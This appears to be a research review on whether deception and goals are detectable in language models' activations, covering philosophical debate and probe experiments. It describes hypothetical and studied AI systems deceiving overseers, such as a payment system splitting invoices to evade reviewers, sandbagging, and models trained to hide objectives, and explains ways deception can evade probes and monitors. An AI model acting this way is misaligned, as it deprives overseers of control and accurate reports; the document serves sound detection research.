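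Beliefs and desires could be natural abstractions for observers, whatever happens inside the agents. Lancaster University's *Instrumentalism 2* describes Dennett's example of three agents who behave alike. Mary is a person, Ruth copies Mary's design, and Sally has a different design. If Mary is a con artist, so are the other two, but a lie detector based on Mary's brain might work on Ruth and fail on Sally.

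Some philosophers hold instead that an agent believes something only if some internal structure expresses it, such as a sentence in a language of thought. On this view, anything that deceives has the relevant internal states by definition. Smith and colleagues side with Dennett, and treat an explicit representation as perhaps sufficient for a belief but not necessary. The choice matters less to an overseer than it might seem, because the harm is the same either way. Sally's victims would lose their money even if she had no internal representation of her beliefs and therefore didn't count as deceiving them on the rival view.

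### Four ways that beliefs and mechanisms can be related

Angelou and Smith's *A problem to solve before building a deception detector* separates two levels of description. "Deceiving" belongs to the *intentional* level, because it applies to a system that acts on beliefs about the consequences of its actions and about other minds. The *algorithmic* level describes how the system works, including a network's activations and the steps that transform them. Interpretability research mostly produces algorithmic descriptions, and building a deception detector from them requires knowing how the two levels are related.

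The most convenient relationship is a *simple correspondence*, in which one internal variable matches one mental state. For example, some language models have a "refusal direction", a pattern in their activations that reliably triggers a refusal. An overseer can measure how strongly this pattern is present instead of asking whether the model has decided to refuse.

But refusal may be an unusually easy case. In *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024), Lewis Smith points out that a variable can represent a decision without representing the reasons for it. Whether a reply is deceptive depends on those reasons. The trading model told its manager, Amy, that its algorithms had identified strong upward potential, and an honest model that had relied on its algorithms could have said the same. A variable for "give this reply" would be the same in both models.

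Deceiving could also be a composite of simpler states, each with its own internal variable. Angelou and Smith list capabilities that strategic deception probably requires, including modelling the world, modelling oneself, modelling other people and pursuing long-term goals. All of these also occur in honest behaviour. A teacher keeps track of what a pupil wrongly believes, and a novelist writes false sentences while predicting how readers will react. A detector would therefore have to recognise the right combination of states and check that they were the reason the model spoke as it did. But the components are common, so researchers can collect thousands of examples of a model inferring what a user believes, without waiting for the model to scheme against them.

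Another possibility is *overlapping copies*. Angelou and Smith imagine a network that stores one fact in three slightly different ways and uses a different one depending on the question's wording. A model might similarly have one mechanism for misleading people in conversation and another for doctoring a spreadsheet. A probe trained only on conversations would miss the doctored spreadsheet. One copy can also take over when another is disabled, so a researcher who disabled one and saw no change might wrongly conclude that it played no part in deception.

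The hardest case for a detector is *tacit representation*, in which a system's behaviour has a regularity that no single internal variable stands for. Angelou and Smith's examples include the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to how many of their neighbours are alive. Some five-cell shapes, called gliders, travel diagonally across the grid, and people can predict their paths without updating every cell, although the rule applies only to each cell and its neighbours. Angelou and Smith also cite Gilbert Ryle's story of a visitor to Oxford who sees the colleges, libraries and offices, then asks where the University is, as if it were another building. Looking for the part of a network that does the deceiving might be the same kind of mistake.

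### Chess without a concept of a discovered attack

In chess, a discovered attack is a move that uncovers an attack by another piece. For example, a knight might give check by moving out of the line between its own rook and the enemy queen. The opponent has to deal with the check, and the rook then takes the queen.

Smith and colleagues describe a program that chooses its moves by tree search. It tries each legal move, each possible reply and so on for several turns, scores the resulting positions, and picks the move that leads to the best score. The program may play discovered attacks so often that an opponent can prepare for them. But it needs no variable for "discovered attack", because in each game the search finds that after the knight moves, every reply loses the queen.

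A complex enough classifier could still detect discovered attacks by reading the board position from the program's memory. But the classifier itself would then be recognising the attacks, using knowledge of chess that the program doesn't have in that form.

In an earlier chess example from Dennett, a programmer complained that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early". This helped predict the program's play, though nothing in the program expressed the belief. Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, asks where the information could be. The program might have a general rule that sets the goal of deploying its highest-rated piece. The code would then not mention moving the queen early, but the goal would appear in the program's memory during play. Similarly, an overseer may find things in a network's activations that aren't apparent from its weights.

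Cummins is more interested in chess programs that bring the queen out early without ever forming the goal of doing so. One program considers moves by its weakest pieces first and turns to stronger pieces only if no move is aggressive enough. Few opening moves are aggressive, so it soon reaches the queen. Another program uses tactics for controlling the centre that good opponents can exploit, leaving only the queen to protect its knights. The second program's behaviour depends partly on how its opponents play, and Cummins remarks that bringing the queen out is really the opponents' goal.

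Deception could arise in a similar way. Suppose developers train a model to write progress reports and reward it when managers accept them without questions. The managers question every reported delay but never the phrase "broadly on track". The model learns to favour that phrase, and the managers come to believe that late projects are on time. A researcher who examined only the network might find only a preference for certain wording.

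Cummins would deny that this model believes it should mislead anyone. On his account, a belief must be available as a premise in reasoning and open to revision in light of evidence. A program that merely executes a rule doesn't believe the rule, just as a rubber band that stretches when pulled has no belief about stretching. By this standard, the report-writing model has only a conditioned habit, like the dog that whines at the door.

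A model that plans by search is harder to dismiss. Suppose it predicts how the managers would react to each possible report and sends the one with the best predicted result. If the managers start checking dates, it switches to a different misleading report. This flexibility separates tactical deception from reflex. The model has to represent the managers' likely reactions, so some components of deceit are explicit, but it doesn't need to mark any of the reports as deceptive.

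### Could a real network work like this?

The extreme case is a model that does no reasoning. Smith and colleagues imagine an enormous table that stores a language model's response to every input. An outside observer might classify some responses as strategic deception, but the table only looks up stored text, so its internals would have no pattern that distinguishes the deceptive entries from the honest ones. A monitor with access to the right answers could still catch a lie, but it would be checking facts rather than detecting deception.

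Nobody could build this lookup table, because storing every possible output of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, would take far more bits than there are atoms in the observable universe. A real network has to compress what it learns, which favors reusing the same machinery across many cases. But compression doesn't guarantee a separate variable for every pattern that observers find useful. The chess program's tree search is a short procedure, and it produces discovered attacks, forks and sacrifices without a variable for any of them.

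Smith and colleagues don't consider this exact mechanism very plausible for language models, and offer it as proof that tacit representation is possible. Lewis Smith would also be fairly surprised to find a literal tree search in a language model's weights. But networks can learn something related to search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* studies the network inside the chess engine Leela, which plays at roughly 2400 Elo, a strong master's level, even without the engine's search program. A model that reasons in activations rather than in words might also do something like search before it answers.

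Smith argues more generally that some knowledge must be tacit. Suppose a network decides how a knight can move by looking up an explicit rule. Something in the network has to apply that rule, and if doing so requires another explicit rule, the regress never ends. At some point the network must be disposed to act correctly without consulting a rule. This argument counts against the idea that everything a network knows has its own labelled variable, but it doesn't show which things are tacit, so deception could still be explicit. Smith thinks there is abundant evidence that networks represent many interesting things explicitly. In a later review of *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, he wrote that he should have been more confident and called the hypothesis wrong, and he named tacit representation as one of the parts most likely to last.

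Deceptive models may also share a mechanism that isn't a hidden variable. In 2025, Smith and colleagues observed that models deceiving strategically reliably wrote out their intention in their reasoning, and struggled to carry out complicated plans without doing so. An overseer could use this regularity without understanding the network, as long as models needed to reason in readable text.

### *Deep Deceptiveness*

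In *Deep Deceptiveness* (2023), the safety researcher Nate Soares gives a different reason to doubt that a deceptive model must contain an internal state that stands for deceiving. He argues that "deceptiveness is not a simple property of thoughts". If deceiving its overseers would help a system achieve its aims, that is a fact about the world, and a system that is good at finding and using helpful facts will tend to use it.

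If developers penalise every thought their tools identify as deceptive, Soares expects this to appear to work while the system is immature. As the system learns more general techniques, such as restating a problem in abstract terms, it gains other ways to get the benefits of deception. None of these techniques is deceptive in itself, and developers can't train them away without crippling the system.

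For example, developers might train the payment system never to think about evading its reviewers. The system then finds that payments above £10,000 take three days longer than smaller ones, so it applies a general routine for reducing delays and splits a £12,000 invoice into two £6,000 payments. Human review caused the delay, so the reviewers now wrongly believe that no large payment has gone out, although no step in the system's reasoning concerned them. Under Thormann's definition this isn't strategic deception, because the system had no desire to make anyone believe anything. It would count under a functional definition, and either way the reviewers have lost control of large payments.

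*Truth and Advantage* makes the same argument using the shape of the Earth as an example. Developers could train a system to avoid considering whether the Earth is round. If the system can still invent trigonometry and telescopes, it will eventually come across some consequence of the Earth being round. A detector built to flag thoughts about the Earth's shape may not recognise that consequence.

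Soares sees two possible solutions. Developers could build a system whose aims wouldn't benefit from deception, so that it could consider the question freely and conclude that it should be honest. Or they could ensure that it never combines its techniques in a way that exploits the benefits of deception. He accepts that the second is possible in principle, but thinks it would require understanding the system's workings far better than penalising overt deception does.

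Soares bases his case on an invented story, which he calls fanciful, and presents no experiments. Mark Xu of ARC, an alignment research group, asked why the system in the story would find such an elaborate workaround instead of a more mundane one. Soares thought the question was fair and left it open. His general point doesn't depend on the story's details, but such details do affect how soon real systems would behave this way.

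### Would a system that valued honesty avoid the problem?

Steven Byrnes, another safety researcher, replied that Soares's imagined system was bound to fail because it applied its intelligence to only one of its two aims. It wanted to finish its task, but its honesty was a trained reflex, which a clever system will get around. Byrnes proposed giving it an equally strong desire to act with integrity, one that it endorses when it reflects on its own desires. It would then search for subtle ways its plans might mislead people, just as it searches for ways to finish the task.

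Byrnes's honest system would presumably need an explicit concept of deceiving, because it has to check its plans for deceit, but Soares's deceiver doesn't need one. If both are right, an overseer who finds no representation of deceiving in a system shouldn't take that as a sign of honesty.

A commenter doubted that training could produce this desire, arguing that penalties for deceptive thoughts would create "flinches", which a system that examined them would probably treat as obstacles to its real goal. Byrnes saw no reason why the task must override the desire. Suppose an agent divides ten hours between two aims and tries to maximise the product of the hours it spends on each. An even split scores 5 × 5 = 25, a nine-to-one split scores 9, and abandoning either aim scores 0, so the agent would keep both aims however long it reflected. The example shows that a stable balance is possible,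 but not that training would produce one.

The commenter replied that honesty is at a disadvantage because "avoid deception" is a less natural category than a concrete engineering goal. There are 2¹⁰⁰ ways to sort 100 new transcripts into deceptive and honest, and the labels on earlier transcripts don't logically rule out any of them. A learner sorts them as intended only if it already favours the intended category, as it would a natural abstraction. Someone else pointed out that nobody can define poetry precisely either, yet language models learned to write it. The commenter answered that a mistake about what counts as a poem is harmless, while a capable system could do great damage in borderline cases that its concept of deception misses.

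Language models have a better chance of learning the right category than this argument suggests, because they learn to predict human writing. The commenter's worry about the category's edges still applies, however. Byrnes accepted that punishment may be a poor way to make a system honest. A system that finds thoughts of deception unpleasant may avoid asking whether its plan is deceptive, much as people avoid asking whether they are wrong.

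Another critic thought the approach would almost certainly fail, because a system has to be quite capable before it can understand honesty well enough to endorse it, and by then it may already be dangerous. Byrnes replied that a less capable system is easier to contain, and that habits it hasn't yet endorsed could restrain it in the meantime. He had little faith in simple rewards and penalties himself. He claimed only that failure isn't inevitable, and nothing in the exchange refutes that.

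### Detecting "believes X but says not-X"

Critics of Angelou and Smith argued that overseers may not need a general theory of how mental states relate to mechanisms. One commenter suggested that if a model's belief in a fact, such as that Paris is the capital of France, corresponds in a simple way to something in its mechanisms, researchers can build a detector for cases where the model believes X but says not-X. This detector would catch all intentional lying. If strategic deception is always a kind of intentional lying, a model that never triggers the detector isn't strategically deceiving anyone.

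Smith liked the plan but doubted the first step. A network might store the capital of France in a simple way, but that wouldn't show that it stores "this safeguard is adequate" or "I can't find any security flaws in this program" in the same way. A model may have to work out such judgements each time. Smith also asked how the detector would select the belief to look up. Researchers would have to locate every relevant fact in advance or find a way to identify the right one as the model responds.

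Even human beliefs can be hard to specify this precisely. Smith and colleagues give the example of someone who arrives at the office and says they left their keycard at home. The person might believe it is on the bed, in a coat pocket or just somewhere in the house, and there may be no fact about which of these they believe.

Smith's other objection was that some strategic deception isn't lying. A bullshitter says whatever the listener wants to hear without caring whether it is true. The commenter replied that a language model might still represent whether a statement is true even when that doesn't affect what the model says, in which case the detector could still work. A detector that compares beliefs with statements would also miss misleading truths, since the philosopher who books a table as "Dr." believes what they are saying. At best, the shortcut would catch outright lies about facts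 that the model represents simply. That would still be valuable, since many frauds require an outright lie at some point.

Another critic expected many partial solutions to be very useful in practice, and thought Angelou and Smith were too confident that even much more interpretability research would not produce a reliable detector. Smith partly agreed. He still considered simple correspondence unlikely in general, but said he should perhaps have given more weight to the possibility that it happens to hold for deception. He also allowed that researchers might be able to build a probe for one particular undesirable behaviour without solving the general problem. Researchers would still have to decide which examples count as lying. They usually have to judge this from behaviour, which brings back the labelling problems that Smith, Chughtai and Nanda describe.

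Angelou remained more cautious. Even if some mental states match single variables, the ones that matter for safety may not, and researchers may not find those that do before systems are capable of serious deception.

### A natural abstraction with no matching variable

Deception could be a natural abstraction for everyone who watches a system even if no variable inside the system corresponds to it. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem relates the latent variables in observers' models of what they observe. The earlier calculation about batches of checked statements used only how often each type of speaker makes false statements, so it would give the same answer for a person, a planner that searches like the chess program, or an impossibly large lookup table.

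The internals could still contain information about deceit. No single molecule in a gas has a temperature, yet someone who knows every molecule's speed can calculate the temperature from their average energy. Deceiving could be spread across thousands of activations and be just as easy to recover, since an average is a weighted sum and a linear probe computes one too. At the other extreme, the only general way to find out whether the chess program will play a discovered attack may be to run its search. If deceit were like that, an overseer would have to put the system in the relevant situation and see what it does, and a system that recognises tests could behave well during them.

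Lewis Smith distinguishes finding examples of worrying behaviour from guaranteeing that there is none. If researchers find a variable that is active across many kinds of deceit, they can use it as a warning sign, whatever the philosophical status of the model's beliefs. But a network may still deceive even if they catalogue all its variables and find none that stands for deceiving.

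## Have experiments found a common representation of deception in language models?

If language models have learned deception as a natural abstraction and apply it to their own conduct, their activations should show a similar pattern across many kinds of deceit. A probe trained on lies about geography should also detect a concealed insider trade. It should work whether or not anyone has told the model to lie, and a probe built for one model should work on another after some translation between their activations. Researchers tested all three predictions in 2025 and 2026. Success would be good evidence that overseers can detect deceit from a model's activations, but failure wouldn't show that deception is an unnatural category, since a model's deceit may have no single variable behind it.

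Most of these studies measure a probe by its AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen lie a higher score than a randomly chosen honest answer. A perfect probe has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. A probe with an AUROC below 0.5 tends to rank honest answers as more deceptive than lies.

### From facts about whales to insider trading

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, trained a probe on simple material and tested it on more elaborate deceit by Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. Each training example instructs the model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, then supplies a factual statement as the model's reply. Goldowsky-Dill's team discarded the activations from the last five tokens (words or parts of words),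 so the probe gets "The blue whale is the" but not the end of the sentence. The probe therefore can't learn whether the statement is true, only how the instruction has changed the model's internal state.

The probe worked in situations very different from its training examples, with an AUROC above 0.96 when the model hid insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety evaluation. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also reported that it caught at least 96% of deceptive replies at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, could reproduce this result only by copying an apparent error in the published code, which set the alarm threshold from the scores of individual tokens instead of whole replies. When they corrected the error, detection in a set of role-play scenarios fell from 96% to 73.2%. The correction doesn't affect the AUROC, which doesn't depend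 on the threshold.

The training instructions used the ordinary human concept of a deceptive person, yet the probe also responded to the model's own conduct in a trading scenario where no prompt had told the model to deceive anyone. These results were encouraging, but the probe also flagged fiction writing and some completely honest replies, so it may have detected something broader than deceit.

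### Kinds of lie that the probe misses

Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues (2025) built *Liars' Bench* to test detectors on a wider range of lies. It contains 72,863 lies and honest replies by four open-weight models. A reply counts as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently asserts when it has no reason to lie. The table gives AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B on six of the benchmark's seven datasets. The layer-20 probe comes from *Liars' Bench*. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) trained another probe in the same way at layer 40, halfway through the model.

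| Kind of lie | Layer 20 | Layer 40 |
|---|---|---|
| *Instructed deception*: the prompt encourages the model to state falsehoods about the world | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| *Convincing game*: the model tries to convince the user of something false about itself, such as that it is human | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| *Insider trading*: the model hides its use of a tip | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| *Harm-pressure choice*: the model gives a wrong answer to a hazardous multiple-choice question that it can answer | 0.41 | 0.68 |
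| *Harm-pressure knowledge report*: the model denies knowing the answer to such a question | 0.12 | 0.94 |
| *Gender secret*: a model trained to know the user's gender denies knowing it | 0.45 | 0.52 |

The remaining dataset contains false answers by models that the researchers trained to give them whenever a certain kind of trigger phrase appears.

Neither layer works for every kind of lie. Moving the probe to layer 40 made false denials of knowledge detectable but lost the good result on insider trading, which had made the approach look promising. A probe can also have a high AUROC and still be useless as an alarm. At layer 40, the probe usually ranked false denials of knowledge above the honest answers in the same dataset, but it caught none of the 139 lies when the threshold was set to flag 1% of replies to ordinary instructions. A second language model that reads the transcript was the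 best detector overall, but it couldn't detect these denials either, because the transcript doesn't show what the first model knows.

The activations may still contain the information that these probes missed. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, ran similar tests on the open-weight model Mistral-Small-24B. On denials of knowledge, an ordinary probe had an AUROC of 0.14 at one depth in the network and 0.13 at another. A probe trained on half of that dataset and tested on the other half reached 0.94 and 0.95. On the gender secret, the scores rose from 0.40 and 0.56 to 1.00 at both depths. The comparison isn't exact, because the probes trained on these datasets read the activations after a follow-up question about whether the last reply was deceptive. Still, a probe can detect most of these kinds of lie if it is trained on examples of them. That could happen even if each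 kind had its own mechanism, or if the probe had learned some incidental difference between the lies and the honest answers, such as their topics.

### One direction or several?

A linear probe's weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, and the probe measures how far each activation pattern lies along it. Natarajan and colleagues asked whether a single direction could detect every kind of deception. They wrote pairs of honest and dishonest instructions for 16 kinds, from white lies to forgery, trained a probe on the activations of Google's Gemma 2 9B for each pair, and tested the probes on ten datasets.

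The original "deceptive person" probe had an average AUROC of 0.689. The best all-purpose replacement reached 0.721, and choosing the best specialised probe for each dataset gave 0.797. Natarajan and colleagues chose those specialised probes after seeing the scores, which raises the last figure, so they also generated datasets whose kind of deception they knew in advance. The probe matching that kind of deception beat the original in 12 of 16 cases, but was among the three best probes in only eight.

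The 16 specialised probes fell into four groups, and those for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies gave very similar scores across all the test replies. The probes overlapped more than we would expect if each kind of deception had a separate mechanism, but less than we would expect if all kinds shared a single representation.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, reached a similar conclusion by studying truth and falsehood in Llama-3.3-70B. They collected statements that were true or false by definition, by logic, as a matter of fact, within a work of fiction, or as descriptions of ethical conduct. Probes trained on any one type worked well on the others and on some earlier tests of deception. But the probes scored only about 0.55, little better than chance, on sycophantic lies, where the model answered a science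 or maths question and then changed its answer because a user who claimed relevant expertise preferred a different one.

When Ying and colleagues trained a probe on all the datasets together, it did well on every one. So a direction common to all the datasets exists, even though probes trained on a single dataset don't find it. After removing the most general directions from the activations, they could still find others that worked for only one type of truth. They conclude that both general and specific directions exist.

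Testing a probe on the kinds of lie it was trained on doesn't show whether it would detect a new kind. Al Zami and colleagues ran a better test, using datasets left out of training. On Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on one dataset averaged 0.732 on the others, while probes trained on all but one averaged 0.850 on the one left out. More varied training data thus helps a probe detect unfamiliar kinds of lie, as we would expect if the representation were partly shared.

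Ying and colleagues also found that the overlap depends on the model's training. Probes for factual truth detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74 before Llama-3.3-70B was trained as a chat assistant, but only 0.62 afterwards. This counts against the idea that all capable learners arrange these concepts in the same way. It matters less for strategic deception, which doesn't include habitual flattery.

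### With and without an instruction to lie

Researchers mostly study lies they have told a model to tell, rather than the uninstructed lies that overseers worry about. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared both kinds in Llama-3.1-70B. Each prompt described a scenario, stated a fact and asked about it. Some prompts told the model to be honest, to make something up or to leave something out. Others only gave it an incentive to deceive, and another language model judged whether it did.

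At layer 35, the directions for instructed and spontaneous deceit had a cosine of 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, where 1 means identical directions and about 0 means unrelated ones. Luikham scored the probes by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies passed, so guessing gives 0.5. Probes trained on spontaneous deceit scored 0.98 on instructed deceit. Overseers need probes trained on instructed deceit to detect spontaneous deceit, and the best score on that test was 0.89, compared with 0.93 for probes trained on spontaneous deceit itself.

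Distinguishing the kinds of deceit was much harder. A probe trained to sort instructed replies into fabrications, omissions and honest answers recognised only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions, though it classified almost all the honest replies correctly.

Luikham also changed the model's behaviour by adding these directions to its activations, a technique called *steering*. Adding the instructed fabrication direction raised the average fabrication score in spontaneous scenarios from 6 to 85 out of 100. Subtracting it made 97% of the fabricated replies honest, compared with 35% for random directions, though the model had produced few fabrications. These results show that the direction can affect what the model does, whereas a probe shows only a correlation. However, the directions that steered best came from the end of the prompt, where the instructed and spontaneous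 directions were almost unrelated at layer 35, so two different internal changes may produce similar deceit.

Training a model to lie is a harder test than giving it an incentive to do so. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to lie, starting from two versions of Alibaba's Qwen. One kind believes the user is female but denies knowing the user's gender. If the user asks it to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it writes the feminine "allée" and explains why in its written reasoning. The researchers used such reasoning to check that the models held the beliefs they were denying.

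They then built new probes for each model using the method of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. Median balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 on lies requested by a prompt to 0.52 on lies the models had been trained to tell. The AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so the probes still tended to rank lies above honest replies, but the threshold for flagging a lie no longer separated the two. Another probe reads the activations when the model answers "did you lie in the last message?", and its score fell from 0.81 to 0.65.

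The two declines seem to have different causes. The first probe scored 0.5 even when Cooney and colleagues only prompted an ordinary Qwen model to keep the gender secret, so it couldn't detect this kind of lie even without special training. The "did you lie" probe scored 0.85 on the prompted version, which suggests that the extra training damaged the signal it relied on. A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained lies, but Cooney and colleagues had kept only cases where the reasoning revealed the hidden belief, which favoured that method.

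### Carrying a probe to another model

The same method might produce a working deception probe in each model, or a probe built in one model might work in another. The first possibility is easier to test. Cooney and colleagues built new probes for 31 open-weight models, with between 2 billion and 1 trillion parameters, and had each model tell many kinds of lies on request. Probes built with the method of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had balanced accuracies from 0.64 to 0.95, with higher scores in more capable models. This trend is consistent with the idea that better learners converge on a common representation of deception. But more capable models may also just follow instructions to lie more consistently, which would make their lies easier to detect.

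Other methods have been less reliable across models. In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) had models play honest and deceptive characters and used the difference between the average activations for the two types of character. This improved transfer between most pairs of datasets. Al Zami and colleagues added characters who pretend not to know things, and tested the resulting direction on four larger models. It transferred better than ordinary probes on Llama (0.916 against 0.732), Mistral and Gemma, but worse on Qwen (0.453 against 0.559). Qwen had often failed to stay in character, so they rewrote the prompts, which raised the share of fully convincing performances from 28% to 69%, but the direction still did worse than ordinary probes.

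*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) also reports that lie detectors worked fairly well for Llama models but less well for Qwen models. The detectors were trained on MASK, a set of scenarios that pressure models to lie, and tested on DolusChat, a collection of deceptive conversations. For Qwen models, a threshold that caught 90% of deceptive replies also flagged more than 30% of truthful ones.

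Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, tried the harder test of moving one probe between models. Activations from different models aren't directly comparable, since the models may have different numbers of them, in no common order. Nyoma therefore ran the same 48 neutral prompts through each model and described every other activation pattern by its similarity to the 48 patterns those prompts produced, much as one can describe a place by its distances from a set of landmarks.

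Using these descriptions, a probe trained on one of three small models from different developers (Qwen2.5-1.5B, Phi-3-mini and SmolLM2-1.7B) detected lies in the other two with an average AUROC of 0.933. The average was 0.821 when the style of lie also changed, from role-play to a bluffing game or the reverse.

However, the prompts that asked for lies were longer than the others, so Nyoma padded the honest ones with filler. Probes still transferred between Qwen and SmolLM2, with AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.90, but the AUROC of Qwen's probe on Phi-3 fell from 0.96 to nearly 0. The filler seemed to disturb Phi-3's activations, so it is unclear whether the probe's original success on Phi-3 depended on prompt length. The experiment also used only 24 facts, and both the role-play and the bluffing game asked the model for a falsehood. Different models may well share a representation of having been asked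 to say something false, but overseers need one that is also present when a model deceives without being asked.

### Which examples are really deceptive?

All these scores are valid only if the researchers labelled the examples correctly. Smith and colleagues argue that nobody yet has a reliable set of examples of strategic deception, for three reasons.

A model's false answer might be a conditioned reflex rather than an attempt to hide a belief. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of open-weight models that researchers had trained to hide something, and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. An earlier model, trained to believe that its user was female, still assumed that the user was male in 23% of tests on new situations.

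The model might also be playing a part. In one MASK scenario, the model plays a secret service agent whom the president questions about a security breach. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a false assurance, along with stage directions about its posture and expression. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who would write prompts like those in MASK, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. Gemini may have been saying false lines as an actor does, without trying to fool anyone.

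Finally, a prompt that seems to make a model lie may instead change what it believes. In an experiment inspired by the convincing game, Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen. Gemini then said it was Qwen and maintained this under questioning. It gave up the claim only in response to strong evidence or prompts that resembled attempts to break its safeguards. In the MASK scenarios, by contrast, Gemini almost always identified itself correctly when told to stop role-playing. Smith and colleagues conclude that Gemini probably believed it was Qwen, in which case its answer was honest.

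Ordinary labelling errors add to the difficulty. When Cooney and colleagues used another model to check the harm-pressure choice dataset, that model's answer differed from the supposedly correct one in 34% of the examples labelled as lies. Such problems make probe results hard to interpret, because a good probe would appear to fail if many of the "lies" were sincere, and a poor one would appear to transfer if two datasets both consisted of role-play.

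### Deceit, or talk about deceit?

The original probe's training examples differed only in whether the instruction mentioned an honest or a deceptive person. The probe could therefore have learned to detect the topic of deception, or an instruction to play a deceiver, instead of an attempt to deceive. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes and found that the choice of instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in their scores, while the choice of facts accounted for 2.5%. They infer that the probes detect an intent to deceive, but the scores of probes that detected only the instruction would also depend heavily on its wording.

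One of their examples supports this suspicion. A prompt told the model to act as a Boeing spokesperson and emphasise safety, even if that meant leaving things out. An airline executive then asked whether the company had known about software problems in the 737 MAX before its crashes. The model answered truthfully, but the original probe flagged the answer as deceptive. A probe trained on instructions about outright lies correctly classified it as honest. The original probe may have responded to the conflict between the truthful answer and the role.

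Ying and colleagues separated falsehood from role-play more systematically. They told the model to pretend to be dishonest, supplied true and false statements as its replies, and labelled the true ones as lies because they departed from the assigned role. A probe that tracked only falsehood would then score close to 0, and one that tracked only departures from the role would score close to 1. A probe that detected only the instruction would score about 0.5, because every example contains it. The probes scored about 0.55, which is consistent with detecting the instruction, although a mixture of opposing signals could give the same result.

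A probe can also respond to wording rather than deception. Most lies in the knowledge-report dataset are denials, such as "I do not know the answer", whereas most honest replies claim knowledge. Al Zami and colleagues found that checking only whether a reply was a denial, without using any activations, separated lies from honest replies with an AUROC of 0.916. One of their directions, built from characters who feign ignorance, flagged 88% of the lies but also 95% of the honest denials, even though it had appeared to work well on this dataset.

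They therefore compared 78 lies with 112 honest replies that used exactly the same sentence. On Llama, their main role-play directions scored between 0.71 and 0.72. Random directions can reach 0.733 on the same replies, so these scores are no evidence that the role-play directions detect lying. The researchers found a better direction by attaching the same denial to questions the model could answer and to questions nobody could answer, then taking the difference in activations. This *knowledge direction* scored 0.793 on Llama and 0.840 on Mistral, both above the range of random directions. It barely exceeded that range on Qwen and failed on Gemma, where there were only 34 lies to test.

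The knowledge direction seems to detect whether the model knows an answer. This is only one component of deceit, because a model that knows the answer can either give it or lie by saying "I do not know." Even this component isn't fully established, because the lies and honest denials were responses to different questions, and the direction could be detecting some other difference between those questions.

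A better experiment would keep the question and the reply the same. Researchers could teach a fact to one copy of a model, leave another copy ignorant of it, and give both a reason to conceal such facts. If both replied "I don't know", only the copy that had learned the fact would be lying. The gender-secret models allow a rough version of this test. Al Zami and colleagues passed the same transcripts through the trained Llama model and the original one. The knowledge direction separated lies from honest denials with an AUROC of 0.861 in the trained model and 0.629 in the original, so the words in the transcripts alone didn't produce the result. But random directions could reach 0.824 in the trained model, and the knowledge direction failed on the equivalent Mistral model, with an AUROC of 0.440.

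The test would also need cases where deceit is mentioned but doesn't occur, such as an accurate summary of a fraud trial, or a true answer from a model told to play a con artist. A probe for deceiving should not flag these, but should flag the unrequested "I don't know". To rule out the denials being a reflex, the researchers could tell the model that the listener already knows the fact and check whether the denials stop. If a probe built in one model passed all these checks in a separately trained model, the result would be hard to explain without a shared representation of deceit.

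## Have experiments found a model's own goals represented inside it?

With a perfect deception probe, an overseer could learn that a model was deceiving someone, but not what it was trying to achieve. Researchers have therefore looked for goals as well, but "finding a goal" inside a model can mean several things. A model *represents* a goal when, for example, it reads a thriller and predicts what the villain will do next. It represents a goal *as its own* if it uses the goal to describe itself or predict its own later conduct. A goal *drives* the model if changing the goal, or changing what the model believes would achieve it, changes what the model does. One of these can be true without the others. *E. coli* behaves as though sugar were its goal but presumably represents no goal, and people can be sincerely wrong about why they do things.

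In most experiments, researchers first train a goal or habit into a model so they know what there is to find.

### A planted objective

Marks and colleagues carried out the best-known experiment of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Developers often train chatbots with a *reward model*, a second network that predicts how highly people would rate each reply. Reward models make systematic mistakes, and the hidden objective was to exploit those mistakes. The researchers first trained a language model on synthetic documents about 52 biases that reward models supposedly have, such as giving higher scores to replies that recommend films. They then trained it to exploit these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

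Four teams investigated the finished model without knowing its objective, and three identified it. Their methods included unusual prompts, searches of the training data, and the features that sparse autoencoders extract from activations. The model had learned to hide its objective only when writing as the assistant, and some prompts exploited this. When Marks and colleagues had it write the user's next message instead, 1.2% of samples revealed something about the biases. When they had it complete a passage explaining why an assistant was behaving strangely, 11.4% did.

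Such disclosures show that the model represents the objective, but not that the objective drives its behavior. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) planted the same objective in Llama-3.3-70B. They obtained similar disclosures from an early version that had been trained on the documents but not yet trained to exploit the biases.

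There is better evidence that the objective drives the finished model. Sheshadri and colleagues left five biases out of the second stage of training, so the model had encountered them only in the documents. Training on the other biases still made it exploit these five more often. If the model had learned only a list of separate habits, we would not expect it to add new ones that served the same purpose.

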